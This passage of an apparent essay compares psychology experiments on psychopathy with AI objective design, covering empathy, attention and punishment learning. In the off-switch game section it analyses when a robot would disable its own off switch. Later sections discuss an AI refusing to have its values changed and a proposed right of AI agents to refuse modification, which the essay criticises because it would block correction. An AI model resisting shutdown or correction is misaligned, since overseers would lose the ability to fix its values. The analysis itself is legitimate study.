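The prison data on charm and verbal control offer some indirect support. They suggest that the traits that make a person good at manipulation can go with decent self-control, and nothing rules out a person who has those traits without the antisocial ones. The high rate of psychopathy that Sanz-García and colleagues found among employees also offers some support, but it is little evidence of how well those employees planned. To show that such people pursue goals as an optimizer does, researchers would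 need to follow callous people for years and check whether they reached the goals they set themselves. Byrnes needs only a few examples, and there are surely some, but a few would not be enough to support Nerantzi's general picture of a type of person.

### Narrow attention and a fixed quantity

An optimizer playing Newman's card game with U equal to the money it wins would use every card to update its estimate of the odds, and would quit when it no longer expected to gain by continuing. A five-second pause would change nothing unless it needed the time to calculate. If its designers had instead set U equal to the number of cards played, it would play all 100 and lose ten coins, even while tracking its losses accurately, and a pause would not change that. Unlike either optimizer, the psychopathic prisoners kept playing when left alone but stopped sooner when made to wait.

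The startle experiment shows a closer but incomplete resemblance. An optimizer that scored points for naming letters would ignore the coloured boxes, since nothing it did could prevent a shock. It would ignore them whether they came before or after the letter, whereas the order mattered for the prisoners.

Any real machine has limited computing power, so it also has to narrow what it considers. But a well-designed one would skip the information least likely to be worth processing, while the psychopathic card players seem to have missed information that was worth money to them.

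"Fixed" therefore means something different in the two cases. The optimizer keeps the same U indefinitely and changes its behaviour whenever that would raise the score. Psychopathic people in these experiments get stuck in one way of behaving for a few minutes, but over a lifetime a psychopathic person may drift from one goal to the next. A psychopathic person may not take in a bystander's scream, whereas the ten-unit machine may record it accurately and carry on because the scream has no effect on x.

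The comparison better fits AI systems that have learned habits and may not maximize any U, such as the CoastRunners boat. Such an agent could continue a routine after the situation had changed and do worse at its own task as a result. This would make it resemble the card players, but it would also make it a worse optimizer.

### The off-switch game

The two kinds of fixation also call for different remedies. For people, the obvious remedy is to redirect attention. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*, a summary by the laboratory behind the startle experiments, mentions preliminary evidence that training based on these attention problems can reduce them. For machines, Russell proposes making them uncertain about their objective, and the argument for this comes from a simple game.

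*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan that may be good or bad for the person. It can disable its off switch and carry out the plan, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends and wait for them to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Its options have these expected values:

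- Disabling the switch and acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the person always makes the right choice.

The robot waits because the person will stop the plan exactly when it would do harm. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, waiting and acting would both be worth 10, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

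People make mistakes, though. If the person chooses correctly with probability q, and the robot assigns probability p (at least one half) to the plan being good, then waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better only when q is greater than p. If the person is right 70 percent of the time, the robot will defer when p is 60 percent but not when it is 95 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

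This limits the remedy, because a robot that learns what people want becomes more certain and has less reason to defer. If it becomes certain of something false, it may disable its off switch for the person's supposed benefit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled people with limited rationality and again proved that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

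Uncertainty gives a robot reason to let a person switch it off only if the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about whether its plan is good. Its goal also has to depend on what that evidence shows. If it treats the decision as a random event, it learns nothing about the plan from being switched off, and it does at least as well by deciding for itself. The ten-unit machine fails the second requirement because it isn't trying to give bystanders what they want, so making it less sure of what they want would not change its behaviour.

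Psychopathy research lends this remedy little support. The trust-game results fit the point about caring, since participants with stronger psychopathic traits seemed to know what their partners expected but gave it less weight. But that point already follows from the mathematics, and no experiment has shown that psychopathic people behave better when they are less certain of their goals. The card game does not show this either. The forced wait that improved players' choices gave them time to use information about their own winnings, whereas the wait in the off-switch game gives somebody else the power to stop the plan. Adding only the five-second pause to the ten-unit machine would delay its output by five seconds without reducing it.

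## Others' distress: whether psychopathic people fail to notice it or fail to mind it

If Newman's group is right about the attention bottleneck, a psychopathic person who ignores a victim's scream may never have registered it. People usually picture a psychopath as someone who hears the scream clearly and doesn't care, and only that kind of person would resemble the ten-unit machine.

### Noticing and minding

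Suppose an agent values its own gain plus w times another person's gain or loss. If an act gains the agent 5 and costs the other person 20, its value to the agent is

$$5 - 20w$$

so the agent goes ahead when w is below 0.25. An agent with w = 0.5 values the act at −5 and refuses. The cut-off also depends on the stakes. If the gain rises from 5 to 12, the cut-off rises to 0.6, and the agent with w = 0.5 goes ahead after all.

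This assumes that the agent takes the whole of the other person's loss into account. Let a be the share of the loss that it does take into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The act is then worth 5 − 20aw, and four different agents would all go ahead with it:

| Agent | w | a when left alone | Value of the act when left alone | Value of the act when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive person | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | −5 |
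| Callous person | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indifferent machine | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Cruel person | −0.1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

An inattentive person and a callous person behave identically until somebody makes them look at the victim, at which point only the inattentive person stops. Better predictions of other people's distress can make someone notice it more without changing how much they mind it.

In real people, failing to notice distress and failing to mind it may be connected, since a person who doesn't care has little reason to look, as Byrnes suggested. Even so, the model shows that an experiment should compare how people react on their own with how they react when someone directs their attention to the victim.

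### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

In the mid-1990s James Blair, who gave psychopathic patients the task about moral rules and conventions, proposed that most people have a "violence inhibition mechanism". He took the idea from research on animals. A dog that is losing a fight may bare its throat, and the winner then usually stops attacking. Blair thought that sad faces and sobs have a similar effect on people, and that children build on it as follows:

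1. A child hits another child, who cries.
2. The crying automatically makes the first child pause and feel uncomfortable.
3. After enough episodes like this, the mere thought of hitting someone brings on the same discomfort.
4. The child comes to avoid hitting people, and to see it as wrong whatever the teacher says.

A child without a working mechanism could see the tears and correctly say that the other child was sad, but would not find the sight unpleasant. In the model, the first child would grow up with a low w rather than a low a.

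Blair's theory implies that psychopathic people react weakly to others' distress but normally to other alarming sights. In 1997 he and his colleagues tested this on 18 psychopathic and 18 non-psychopathic men, classified with the PCL-R. The men looked at pictures of people in distress, threatening pictures and neutral pictures while the team measured their skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. The psychopathic men responded less to the distress pictures, but the groups did not differ reliably in their responses to the other two kinds.

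Other researchers have since found weak reactions to distress in people from the general population who score high on callous or psychopathic traits. In *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses*, the heart rates of people who scored high on callousness changed less when they saw pictures of distress. In *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy*, Alshukri, Lyons and colleagues (2024) screened 369 students for psychopathic traits and invited some of those in the top and bottom fifths to the laboratory. The 23 high scorers had weaker skin responses to pictures of injured hands and feet than the 26 low scorers, and reported less empathy.

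It is less clear that the weakness is specific to distress. With only 18 men in each group, Blair's team would more often than not have missed a fairly large difference (0.6 standard deviations) in responses to threat. According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, other studies have found that prisoners high in psychopathy startle less than other prisoners when they look at images of assaults, mutilation or direct threats. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* reports brain scans of 19 highly psychopathic offenders who watched emotional faces and listened to laughter and crying. Brain areas involved in movement and bodily sensation responded less in these offenders than in 19 other men to almost everything they saw and heard. A fault in a mechanism that responds to distress would not explain a weak response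 to laughter.

Blair's 1997 study also can't show whether the men failed to notice distress or failed to mind it. They only looked at the pictures, so their weak reaction to a crying face could mean that it didn't upset them or that they paid it little attention.

### Two brain-scanning studies that disagree

Harma Meffert and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2013, with 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes their film clips, in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Participants first watched the clips in a scanner as they would watch a favourite film, then watched them again while trying to feel what one of the actors was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find out which parts of the brain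 responded to being touched.

During the first viewing, those parts of the brain were less active in the psychopathic group than in the controls. When the participants tried to share the actors' feelings, the difference became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can share others' feelings fairly normally but do so less spontaneously. This fits the inattentive person in the table.

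This result calls for caution because the difference shrank but did not vanish, and the psychopathic group was small. Brain activity is also not the same as concern, because a man told to feel what a slapped hand feels like could do it by remembering his own hand being slapped, without caring about the person in the film.

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a larger sample. They scanned 121 male prisoners: 37 with PCL-R scores of 30 or more, 44 with intermediate scores and 40 with low scores. The groups were similar in age, IQ and history of drug abuse. The men saw photographs of hands and feet, some of them in painful situations such as a finger caught in a door. Before each block of photographs, the researchers told the men to imagine the events happening either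 to themselves or to someone else.

The anterior insula usually responds both to pain and to the sight of other people's pain. In the highly psychopathic men, it was more active than in the low scorers when they imagined their own pain, but less active when they imagined somebody else's. The right amygdala also responded less as scores for interpersonal-affective traits rose. The correlations with these traits were modest, at −0.27 for the insula and −0.26 for the amygdala, so the traits accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in each region's response.

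Decety and colleagues also found that imagining another person's pain produced more activity in the highly psychopathic men's ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. They suggest that these men may enjoy other people's pain. If so, their w is negative, and they resemble the cruel person in the table more than the indifferent machine. But the correlation with interpersonal-affective traits was only 0.21, and activity in this region is weak evidence of enjoyment.

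The two studies conflict over how psychopathic people respond when told to consider someone else's pain. Meffert's participants responded almost normally, while Decety's did not. The results may differ partly because the instructions did. Meffert's participants were told to try to share the other person's feeling, whereas Decety's prisoners were told to imagine the injury happening to someone else, which a person can do without sharing the feeling. The prisoners also saw each photograph for only 1.4 seconds, and it showed a stranger's limb rather than two people interacting.

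Decety's and Meffert's results may conflict less than they seem to, because Decety and colleagues had no condition in which the prisoners looked at the photographs without instructions. The gap could have been larger without the instruction, and some gap also remained in Meffert's results. To settle this, researchers would need to show the same people the same pictures three times: once with no instruction, once while they imagined a stranger's injury, and once while they tried to share the stranger's feelings.

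Later work gives Decety's result some support. Branchadell, Poy and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 100 female students as they looked at similar pictures. More callous students had a weaker response to pain when they imagined it happening to a stranger, but not when they imagined it happening to themselves. They also describe an earlier study in which participants focused on either the pain's intensity or their own concern. Psychopathic traits predicted a weaker brain response only when participants focused on their concern, which looks more like a failure to mind than a failure to notice. However, participants with stronger psychopathic traits also rated the pain as less intense.

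Nerantzi suggests that psychopathic people ignore others' pain because they tolerate their own so well. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026), a summary of a recent review, offers the same explanation. This is hard to reconcile with Decety's prisoners, who responded strongly when they imagined being hurt themselves. Alshukri's high scorers did report less pain when a machine pressed on a fingertip. Their skin responses were no weaker, but the skin measure was so unreliable under strong pressure that this lack of a difference means little.

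### Seeing through somebody else's eyes

The third experiment, in 2018, did not involve pain. Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers tested 106 male offenders on the task that the LessWrong essay's idea of optional perspective-taking is based on. Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018) describes the task. A participant sees a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure, the avatar, standing in it. He has to confirm how many dots either he or the avatar can see.

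Suppose there are two dots, one of them behind the avatar's back. Most people are slow to confirm that the avatar sees one dot, because their own view of two interferes. They are also slow to confirm that they themselves see two, because the avatar's view interferes even though it is irrelevant. People seem to work out what the avatar sees even when they don't need to.

The psychopathic offenders were as slow as other participants when they had to answer for the avatar, but the avatar's view slowed them less than it slowed others when they had to answer for themselves. Offenders who were less affected by the avatar tended to have more assault charges. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, interprets the result to mean that psychopathic people take another's perspective when it helps them reach a goal and ignore it when it doesn't.

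This is a lot to infer from a task that measures whether people track what somebody can see, which is much simpler than tracking what somebody feels. Other researchers have found that an arrow can slow people down in much the same way as an avatar, so part of the effect may come from the direction the avatar faces. The attention bottleneck would also explain the result, because the avatar's view is irrelevant when participants answer for themselves. Men who shut out irrelevant information would be less affected by an avatar, an arrow or a flashing light. A version of the task with both arrows and avatars could show whether psychopathic offenders ignore people in particular.

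Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast in a wider set of studies, which they reviewed in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*. Psychopathic people could usually work out what others were thinking when a task called for it. Results were mixed for working out what others were feeling, and the difficulties appeared mainly in complicated tasks. For example, callous adolescents were worse than others at judging the feelings of characters in a 15-minute film of a dinner party. Real encounters are more like that film than like a cartoon with a single question beneath it, so people who do well on simple tests may still misread others in ordinary life. Baskin-Sommers also coauthored this review, so a more independent check would be useful.

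### Why the summaries of the evidence disagree

*Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses that both found psychopathy was associated with weaker cognitive empathy as well as weaker affective empathy, with slightly larger effects for affective empathy. These findings contradict the common view, on which Nerantzi relies, that psychopathic people read others normally but don't share their feelings.

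The results also depend on the trait. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (Campos, Rocha and Barbosa, 2023) describes meta-analytic findings that meanness is associated with clear deficits in both kinds of empathy, and disinhibition with smaller ones. Boldness is associated with lower affective empathy but normal cognitive empathy. In the paper's own survey of 515 adults, bolder people reported better cognitive empathy than others. Bold people therefore come closest to Nerantzi's idea of someone who reads others well and feels little for them. But they are also the most likely to overestimate how well they read others, and the survey relied only on self-reports.

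The meta-analytic data have the same limitation, because most of them come from one self-report questionnaire. Part of the link between meanness and low empathy is almost guaranteed, since questionnaires on meanness ask about lack of empathy. Burghart and colleagues gave questionnaires to 50 patients in a secure psychiatric hospital and 315 people from the community. The patients reported much stronger psychopathic traits, but their reported empathy was not significantly lower after adjusting for age, sex and education.

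The 89 percent figure that Green accepted comes from a 2025 systematic review by Larsen and three colleagues, which Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarizes. The review covers 66 studies of a total of 5,711 people whom researchers had assessed with the PCL-R or a related checklist. Some studies used empathy questionnaires and similar assessments, and others asked participants to recognize emotions, usually from faces. Of the 1,672 effects in these studies, 182 (10.89 percent) were statistically significant. Larsen and his colleagues found little evidence that people with high PCL-R scores lack empathy.

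Counting significant results shows how often researchers detected a relationship, while a meta-analysis estimates how strong the relationship is by averaging the results, with more weight given to the more precise ones. Suppose the true correlation between psychopathy and empathy is −0.2, and ten studies of 50 people each test for it. Each study has only about a 28 percent chance of finding a significant result, so roughly seven of the ten would find no significant result. A count would therefore show that most tests failed, even though pooling all 500 people would give an estimate of about −0.2, with a margin of error from roughly −0.3 to −0.1, which excludes zero.

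The number of significant results is strong evidence against a sizeable deficit that shows up on every test, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a real deficit on a few of them. The studies in the 2025 review averaged 87 people. With that many, a true correlation of −0.2 would be significant nearly half the time, so if it applied to every test, Larsen and his colleagues should have counted far more than 182 significant results. A true correlation of about −0.08 on every test would produce roughly 182, but so would a correlation of −0.2 on one test out of seven and no relationship on the other six. Each study also contributed about 25 effects, many of them from the same people, so a single unusual sample can add a lot of results to the total.

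Larsen and his colleagues had a good reason not to do a meta-analysis. More than a third of the studies reported their statistics incompletely, and more than a fifth of all test results were missing altogether, so about half of the results would have been absent or partly guessed. If the available half averaged −0.2 and the missing half averaged zero, a meta-analysis of the available half would give −0.2 when the true average was −0.1. Larsen's team also noticed that null results were more common in high-powered studies (89.29 percent) than in low-powered ones (81.45 percent). High-powered studies should detect real deficits more often, so this pattern suggests that some of the significant results are false positives.

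Both summaries may be roughly right, because they mostly cover different people and different tests. People who describe themselves as callous also describe themselves as unempathic. Prisoners with high PCL-R scores do about as well as others on questionnaires and when asked what a face expresses. Neither finding is much evidence of what the prisoners notice when nobody asks, or how much weight they give to it. Asking someone to name the emotion in a photograph directs his attention to it, so Meffert's and Drayton's results would lead one to expect a normal score.

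### A weight left out and a weight neglected

Together, the experiments suggest that psychopathic people have a somewhat lower a than others when left to themselves. There is also some direct evidence that they have a lower w, though this is less certain. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies said that they would care less than other boys about a victim's feelings after an act of aggression, especially if the act was deliberate and got them something. The weaker sensitivity to guilt in Gong and colleagues' trust game also suggests a lower w. None of these results suggests that w is zero.

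The ten-unit machine has w = 0 because its designers left bystanders out of U. Prompting it to consider the bystanders would raise a, but a times w would still be zero. A real machine with limited computing power might not predict their distress at all, because the prediction could never change its choice. To an observer, this would look the same as optional perspective-taking.

A weight of zero also differs from a small one. A person with w = 0.1 who takes all of the harm into account will refuse to do 20 units of harm to somebody for a gain of 1, because the act is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to them. For any gain, enough harm would deter them. A machine with w = 0 will do any amount of harm to others for the smallest gain. In this respect the fixed-objective optimizer could be much more dangerous than a callous person, and calling it a psychopath understates the problem.

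Researchers could measure a and w separately in people by varying both the payment and the instructions. Volunteers could accept or refuse money for something that costs a stranger 20, and in half the rounds they would first have to describe how the stranger will feel. A volunteer who accepts anything above 4 without the prompt, but only sums above 10 with it, behaves like the inattentive person in the table, while one whose limit is 4 either way behaves like the callous person. This would also test Green's idea that psychopathic people switch off their empathy when they have something to gain. *Thinking about Others' Minds* notes that callous boys with conduct problems can be aggressive even when someone is showing distress, especially if the boys stand to gain from it.

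### Giving machines concern for others

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, argued that engineers were building only part of empathy, and the wrong part. Machines were learning to recognize emotions and respond politely, but had nothing that corresponded to being moved by them. They feared that this would produce sociopathic machines. They proposed first making a robot vulnerable by giving it something like a body to maintain, so that damage would be bad for it. The robot would then learn to relate people's states to its own, until harm to them counted as something like harm to itself.

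Decety's results are a reason for caution about the first step, making the robot vulnerable. The highly psychopathic prisoners were vulnerable and responded strongly to the thought of their own injuries, but less to the thought of other people's. A robot that can be hurt has a reason to protect itself, and may have a new reason to resist being switched off, but the first step gives it no reason to protect anyone else. That reason comes from the second step, which gives other people's harm a weight in the robot's decisions. But if engineers can supply that weight directly, the robot may not need to be vulnerable at all.

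In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) did supply it directly. Active inference is a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts to bring about outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. In their simulations, two such agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent gives weight λ to its partner's points and 1 − λ to its own, which corresponds to w = λ/(1 − λ) in the simpler model.

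Agents that had learned to predict each other almost never cooperated when λ = 0. With the same predictive ability and λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 percent of rounds. This clearly shows that prediction and concern are separate, but the result is unsurprising because the payoffs guarantee most of it. For an agent that looks only one round ahead, defecting at λ = 0 gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so predicting the partner's move can't change its choice. Above λ = 0.4, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so prediction can make a difference only when λ is between 0 and 0.4.

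The agents with λ = 0.6, which weighted their partner's points one and a half times as heavily as their own, were also easy to exploit. They kept cooperating with a selfish partner and did worse by almost 5 points a round. In a separate test, they cooperated with an opponent that always defected, even though they predicted its defections almost perfectly.

Albarracin and colleagues propose that future agents should adjust λ, the weight they give a partner's welfare, to suit the partner. This would protect the agent, but it would also let the agent stop caring about its partner, and one that learned to do so whenever concern conflicted with its own interests would be close to Green's description of a psychopath. People can stop trusting someone and still care what happens to him. For example, someone who stops lending money to a cheat can still call an ambulance for him. An agent with a single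 number for both trust and concern can't do that, so a better design would probably let it stop cooperating without lowering the weight on its partner's welfare.

Planning ahead can increase cooperation without making an agent kinder. Against a partner that copied its previous move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47 percent of the time when it considered only the current round and 95 percent when it considered two, because it predicted that defecting would lose it points later. Malicious and selfish agents can also be almost impossible to tell apart by their behaviour in the game. Agents that placed a negative weight on their partner's points defected in every round, and purely selfish agents defected in 99.9 percent of rounds.

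The simulated agents know exactly how many points each outcome is worth to their partner. Outside a game, designers would have to define a person's welfare for the machine, and a machine that places a large weight on a bad measure of welfare may, as Byrnes fears, drug people to make them happy.

Even if designers get all this right, a system that can rewrite itself might delete its concern for others. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, asks whether people would take a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop them from caring about babies and might even make them enjoy killing babies. She says that people with a moral sense would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward and risked no punishment. An artificial superintelligence could do the equivalent by editing its own code, and its concern for humans might be the only thing preventing it from taking over. She thinks it could still refuse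 to make that edit, provided that the concern was part of its identity and not imposed by threats.

Her argument works without most of its claims about identity. An agent deciding whether to change its values can judge the change only by its present values, so the pill appeals only to someone who doesn't mind what they would do after taking it. Suppose an agent gives other people's losses a weight of w = 0.5 and is considering setting w to zero. Afterwards it would commit the act that gains it 5 and makes somebody else lose 20. By its present values that act is worth 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so it has a reason to leave w alone. If it expected a thousand such opportunities, setting w to zero would look like a loss of 5,000.

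This protection would fail if the reward were big enough to outweigh the 5,000, since w is finite. Sekatskaya is confident that people would refuse any reward, but that would require something stronger than a weight. The protection also works only if concern for others is part of what the agent is trying to achieve. If engineers left U = x and added a separate filter to block harmful actions, removing the filter would let the machine produce more, and nothing in U would count against removing it. An agent that considered other people only when prompted might delete its concern without thinking about the victims. An agent can also refuse only the changes it foresees. Byrnes worried that an objective would gradually displace what a system had learned from people, with no single moment at which the system chose to take the pill.

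Sekatskaya also wants advanced AI agents to have a right not to be modified without their consent. That right would protect mistaken values as well as good ones. Suppose designers meant to give an agent w = 0.5 but gave it 0.2 by accident. The act that gains 5 and harms somebody by 20 then has a value of 1 for the agent, so it would commit the act, but it would not do so after a correction. The agent would refuse the correction by the same reasoning that leads a kind agent to refuse the pill.

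## Punishment: whether psychopathic people and AI systems fail to learn from it in the same way

If an AI agent turns out to care too little about people, its designers can keep training it and penalize it whenever it does harm. Parents and courts also punish people for doing harm, but psychopathic people have a reputation for not responding. The LessWrong essay attributes the impulsive-antisocial traits mainly to weak learning from punishment, and it recommends that engineers make sure AI agents don't share this weakness. This advice makes sense only if psychopathic people are bad at learning from punishment in particular and machines can fail in the same way.

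### Shocks, money and points

The psychologist David Lykken published the founding study in 1957. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* describes how he sounded a buzzer before giving people an electric shock and measured how much they sweated. Psychopathic people sweated less than others while waiting for the shock. On a separate learning task, they were worse at avoiding responses that brought punishment. Lykken proposed the low-fear hypothesis, that threats don't frighten psychopathic people enough to change what they do.

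In a 1970 study by Schmauk, psychopathic people were worse than others at avoiding mistakes punished with a shock, but not at avoiding mistakes that cost them money. They could apparently learn from a penalty they cared about, which fits Byrnes's suggestion that their motives are unusual but their ability to learn is intact.

In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986), Newman and Kosson gave 60 prisoners a task in which they had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. In one version, where the men could win money as well as lose it, psychopathic prisoners responded more often than the others when they should have held back. They did as well as the others in a second version, where the men could win nothing and lost money for either kind of mistake. Neither a general lack of fear nor indifference to money easily explains this difference, because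 both should have hurt their performance in both versions. With so few men, though, the study could have missed a smaller weakness in the version without rewards.

In 2004, James Blair and his colleagues ran the experiment that the LessWrong essay relies on. On each of 80 trials, participants saw one of eight numbers on a screen and chose whether to press a key. Pressing for four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Each number came up ten times. A person who always pressed or never pressed would finish with zero points. Someone who tried every number once and then pressed only for the winners would finish with 36,909 points.

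The psychopathic participants did about as well as others on the winning numbers but kept pressing for the losing ones. Other participants made fewer of these mistakes as the loss got bigger, while psychopathic participants did not. This is some evidence against the idea that they simply find losses less unpleasant. If every loss felt half as bad to them as to other people, losing 2,000 points would still feel much worse than losing one point, so they should have made fewer mistakes on the numbers with bigger losses.

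Blair's task always combined rewards with punishments, so it can't show whether psychopathic people would avoid the losing numbers if there were nothing to win. It is also unclear whether the problem is specific to punishment or to psychopathy. Blair and Morton (2006) found that psychopathic people also made worse decisions based on reward information. *Oxytocin normalizes the implicit processing of fearful faces in psychopathy* notes that antisocial men have trouble learning to gain rewards and avoid punishments whether or not they are psychopathic. In *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning*, offenders outside prison who reported more psychopathic traits made more avoidance errors, but intelligence confounded the relationship.

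### Five ways to keep making the same mistake

Psychologists and AI researchers often describe learning from rewards and punishments with the same rule:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

V is the value the learner expects from an action, and r is the value of what happens. The prediction error, r − V, measures how surprising the outcome was. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each prediction error shifts the expectation.

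Suppose someone expects an action to be worth 5, tries it three times and gets −10 each time. With a learning rate of α = 0.3, the expected value V falls from 5 to 0.5, then to about −2.7 and then to −4.9, so the action looks bad after the second punishment. With α = 0.05, V falls only to about 4.3, 3.5 and 2.9, so the action still looks good after three punishments and doesn't look bad until the eighth.

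A low learning rate is only one reason a person might persist. The table shows how several explanations of psychopathic behaviour would change the example, with α at 0.3 unless stated otherwise.

| Learner | What differs | V after three punishments | V after many more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | −4.9 | Approaches −10 |
| Slow to learn | α is 0.05 | 2.9 | Approaches −10 |
| Low in fear | −10 feels like −2 | 0.4 | Approaches −2 |
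| Narrow in attention | Notices one punishment in three | 0.5 | Approaches −10 |
| Mistaken about the cause | Blames something other than the action | 5 | Stays at 5 |
| Differently motivated | Enjoys the action enough to add 12 to each outcome | 3.0 | Approaches 2 |

Everyone below the ordinary learner still thinks the action is worth repeating after three punishments, so counting errors in a short experiment can't tell them apart. A longer experiment would help, because the slow, fearless and inattentive learners would all eventually stop, while the person who enjoys the action would continue and, by their own standards, be right to do so. Telling people which action lost them points should help someone who was mistaken about the cause but make no difference to someone who enjoys the action.

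The explanations can combine. For example, if Newman is right that psychopathic people have narrow attention, they will also struggle to work out what caused a penalty.

### Fear without avoidance

If low fear causes poor avoidance, people who react weakly to threats should be the ones who fail to learn from punishment. But researchers have often found one of these problems without the other.

There is fairly good evidence linking weak reactions to threats with some psychopathic traits, but not all. In *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues (2019) combined studies of male offenders that measured physical reactions such as sweating and startle. In 12 studies of 1,112 men, those with stronger interpersonal-affective traits reacted less to threats, with a correlation of −0.22. The result was consistent across studies, but it accounts for only about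 5 percent of the variation between men. Nine of the studies also covered impulsive-antisocial traits, whose correlation with reactions to threats was almost exactly zero. Kozhuharova and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with a theory that puts low fear at the core of psychopathy as a whole.

It is also a problem for the LessWrong essay, which uses weak learning from punishment to explain the impulsive-antisocial traits. If that weakness came from low fear, it should accompany the interpersonal-affective traits instead. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior*, a review of research on antisocial young adults, offers some evidence that it does, linking poor learning from punishments and losses mainly to affective traits such as callousness. The calm, calculating people in Nerantzi's argument may therefore respond less to threats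 than impulsive offenders do.

However, a weak physical reaction does not necessarily prevent learning. Arnett and Smith (1992) found that psychopathic people had lower heart rates and fewer sweating responses than others after punishment, yet learned to avoid it just as well. Arnett and colleagues later ran two experiments comparing rival theories by measuring heart rate and response speed. The first favoured an overactive drive towards reward and poor response modulation, at least in psychopathic offenders with low anxiety. The second did not clearly favour any theory.

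Gregory, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *Punishment and psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 12 violent offenders with psychopathy, 20 violent offenders without it and 18 men who had committed no crimes. The men repeatedly chose between two pictures and won or lost 100 points each time. After 20 or 25 choices, the winning picture became the losing one, and the men had to switch to the other picture to keep winning. For some pairs, the feedback was misleading a fifth of the time.

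The three groups made similar numbers of errors. But when the psychopathic offenders lost points for choosing the option that used to win, two brain regions responded more strongly than in the other men. One was the posterior cingulate cortex, which normally becomes less active after a punishment and seems to help signal that it is time to change course. Gregory and colleagues concluded that psychopathic offenders process punishment abnormally but are not simply insensitive to it. A slow learner might even react more strongly to repeated punishment, because it continues to surprise him. In the example above, the third punishment produces a prediction error of about −7 when α is 0.3 and about −14 when α is 0.05.

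That is speculative, since these offenders didn't learn noticeably more slowly than the others. The equal error counts are also weak evidence that they learned normally, because researchers had designed this version of the task to be easy enough for antisocial people to perform normally in the scanner, and the study had only 12 psychopathic offenders, all scoring between 26 and 30 on the PCL-R.

*Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* describes a similar mismatch between reaction and behaviour. Most people hesitate to act when they see a signal they associate with something unpleasant, even if the signal has nothing to do with what they are doing. Among 15 violent offenders with strong psychopathic tendencies and 18 other men, those with higher psychopathy scores hesitated less. Yet their amygdalas responded more to these signals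 while they were learning what the signals meant.

An experiment on rats suggests how an animal could fear a punishment and still not avoid it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019, *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*) trained 48 rats to press two levers for food. After that, pressing one lever still produced food, but about once a minute it also set off a ten-second tone or flashing light that ended in an electric shock to the feet. Over six days, 15 rats learned to avoid that lever. The other 33 pressed both levers slightly less than before but hardly distinguished between them.

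Before the shocks began, the 33 rats had pressed no more than the others, so they were not unusually keen on food. They also stopped pressing during the warning signal about as much as the others did, so they were not fearless. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues think these rats had not worked out that their own presses caused the shocks, although the rats may have known this and been unable to stop.

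In the table, these rats belong with the learner who is mistaken about the cause. The study doesn't show that psychopathic people belong there too. The rats were ordinary laboratory animals, and two-thirds of them had the supposed defect, probably because most presses on the dangerous lever went unpunished, which made the connection hard to learn. A burglar who is arrested for his thirtieth burglary months after committing it has to learn a connection at least as obscure. Researchers could check whether psychopathic people have this problem by asking them, after a task like Blair's, which numbers had lost them points.

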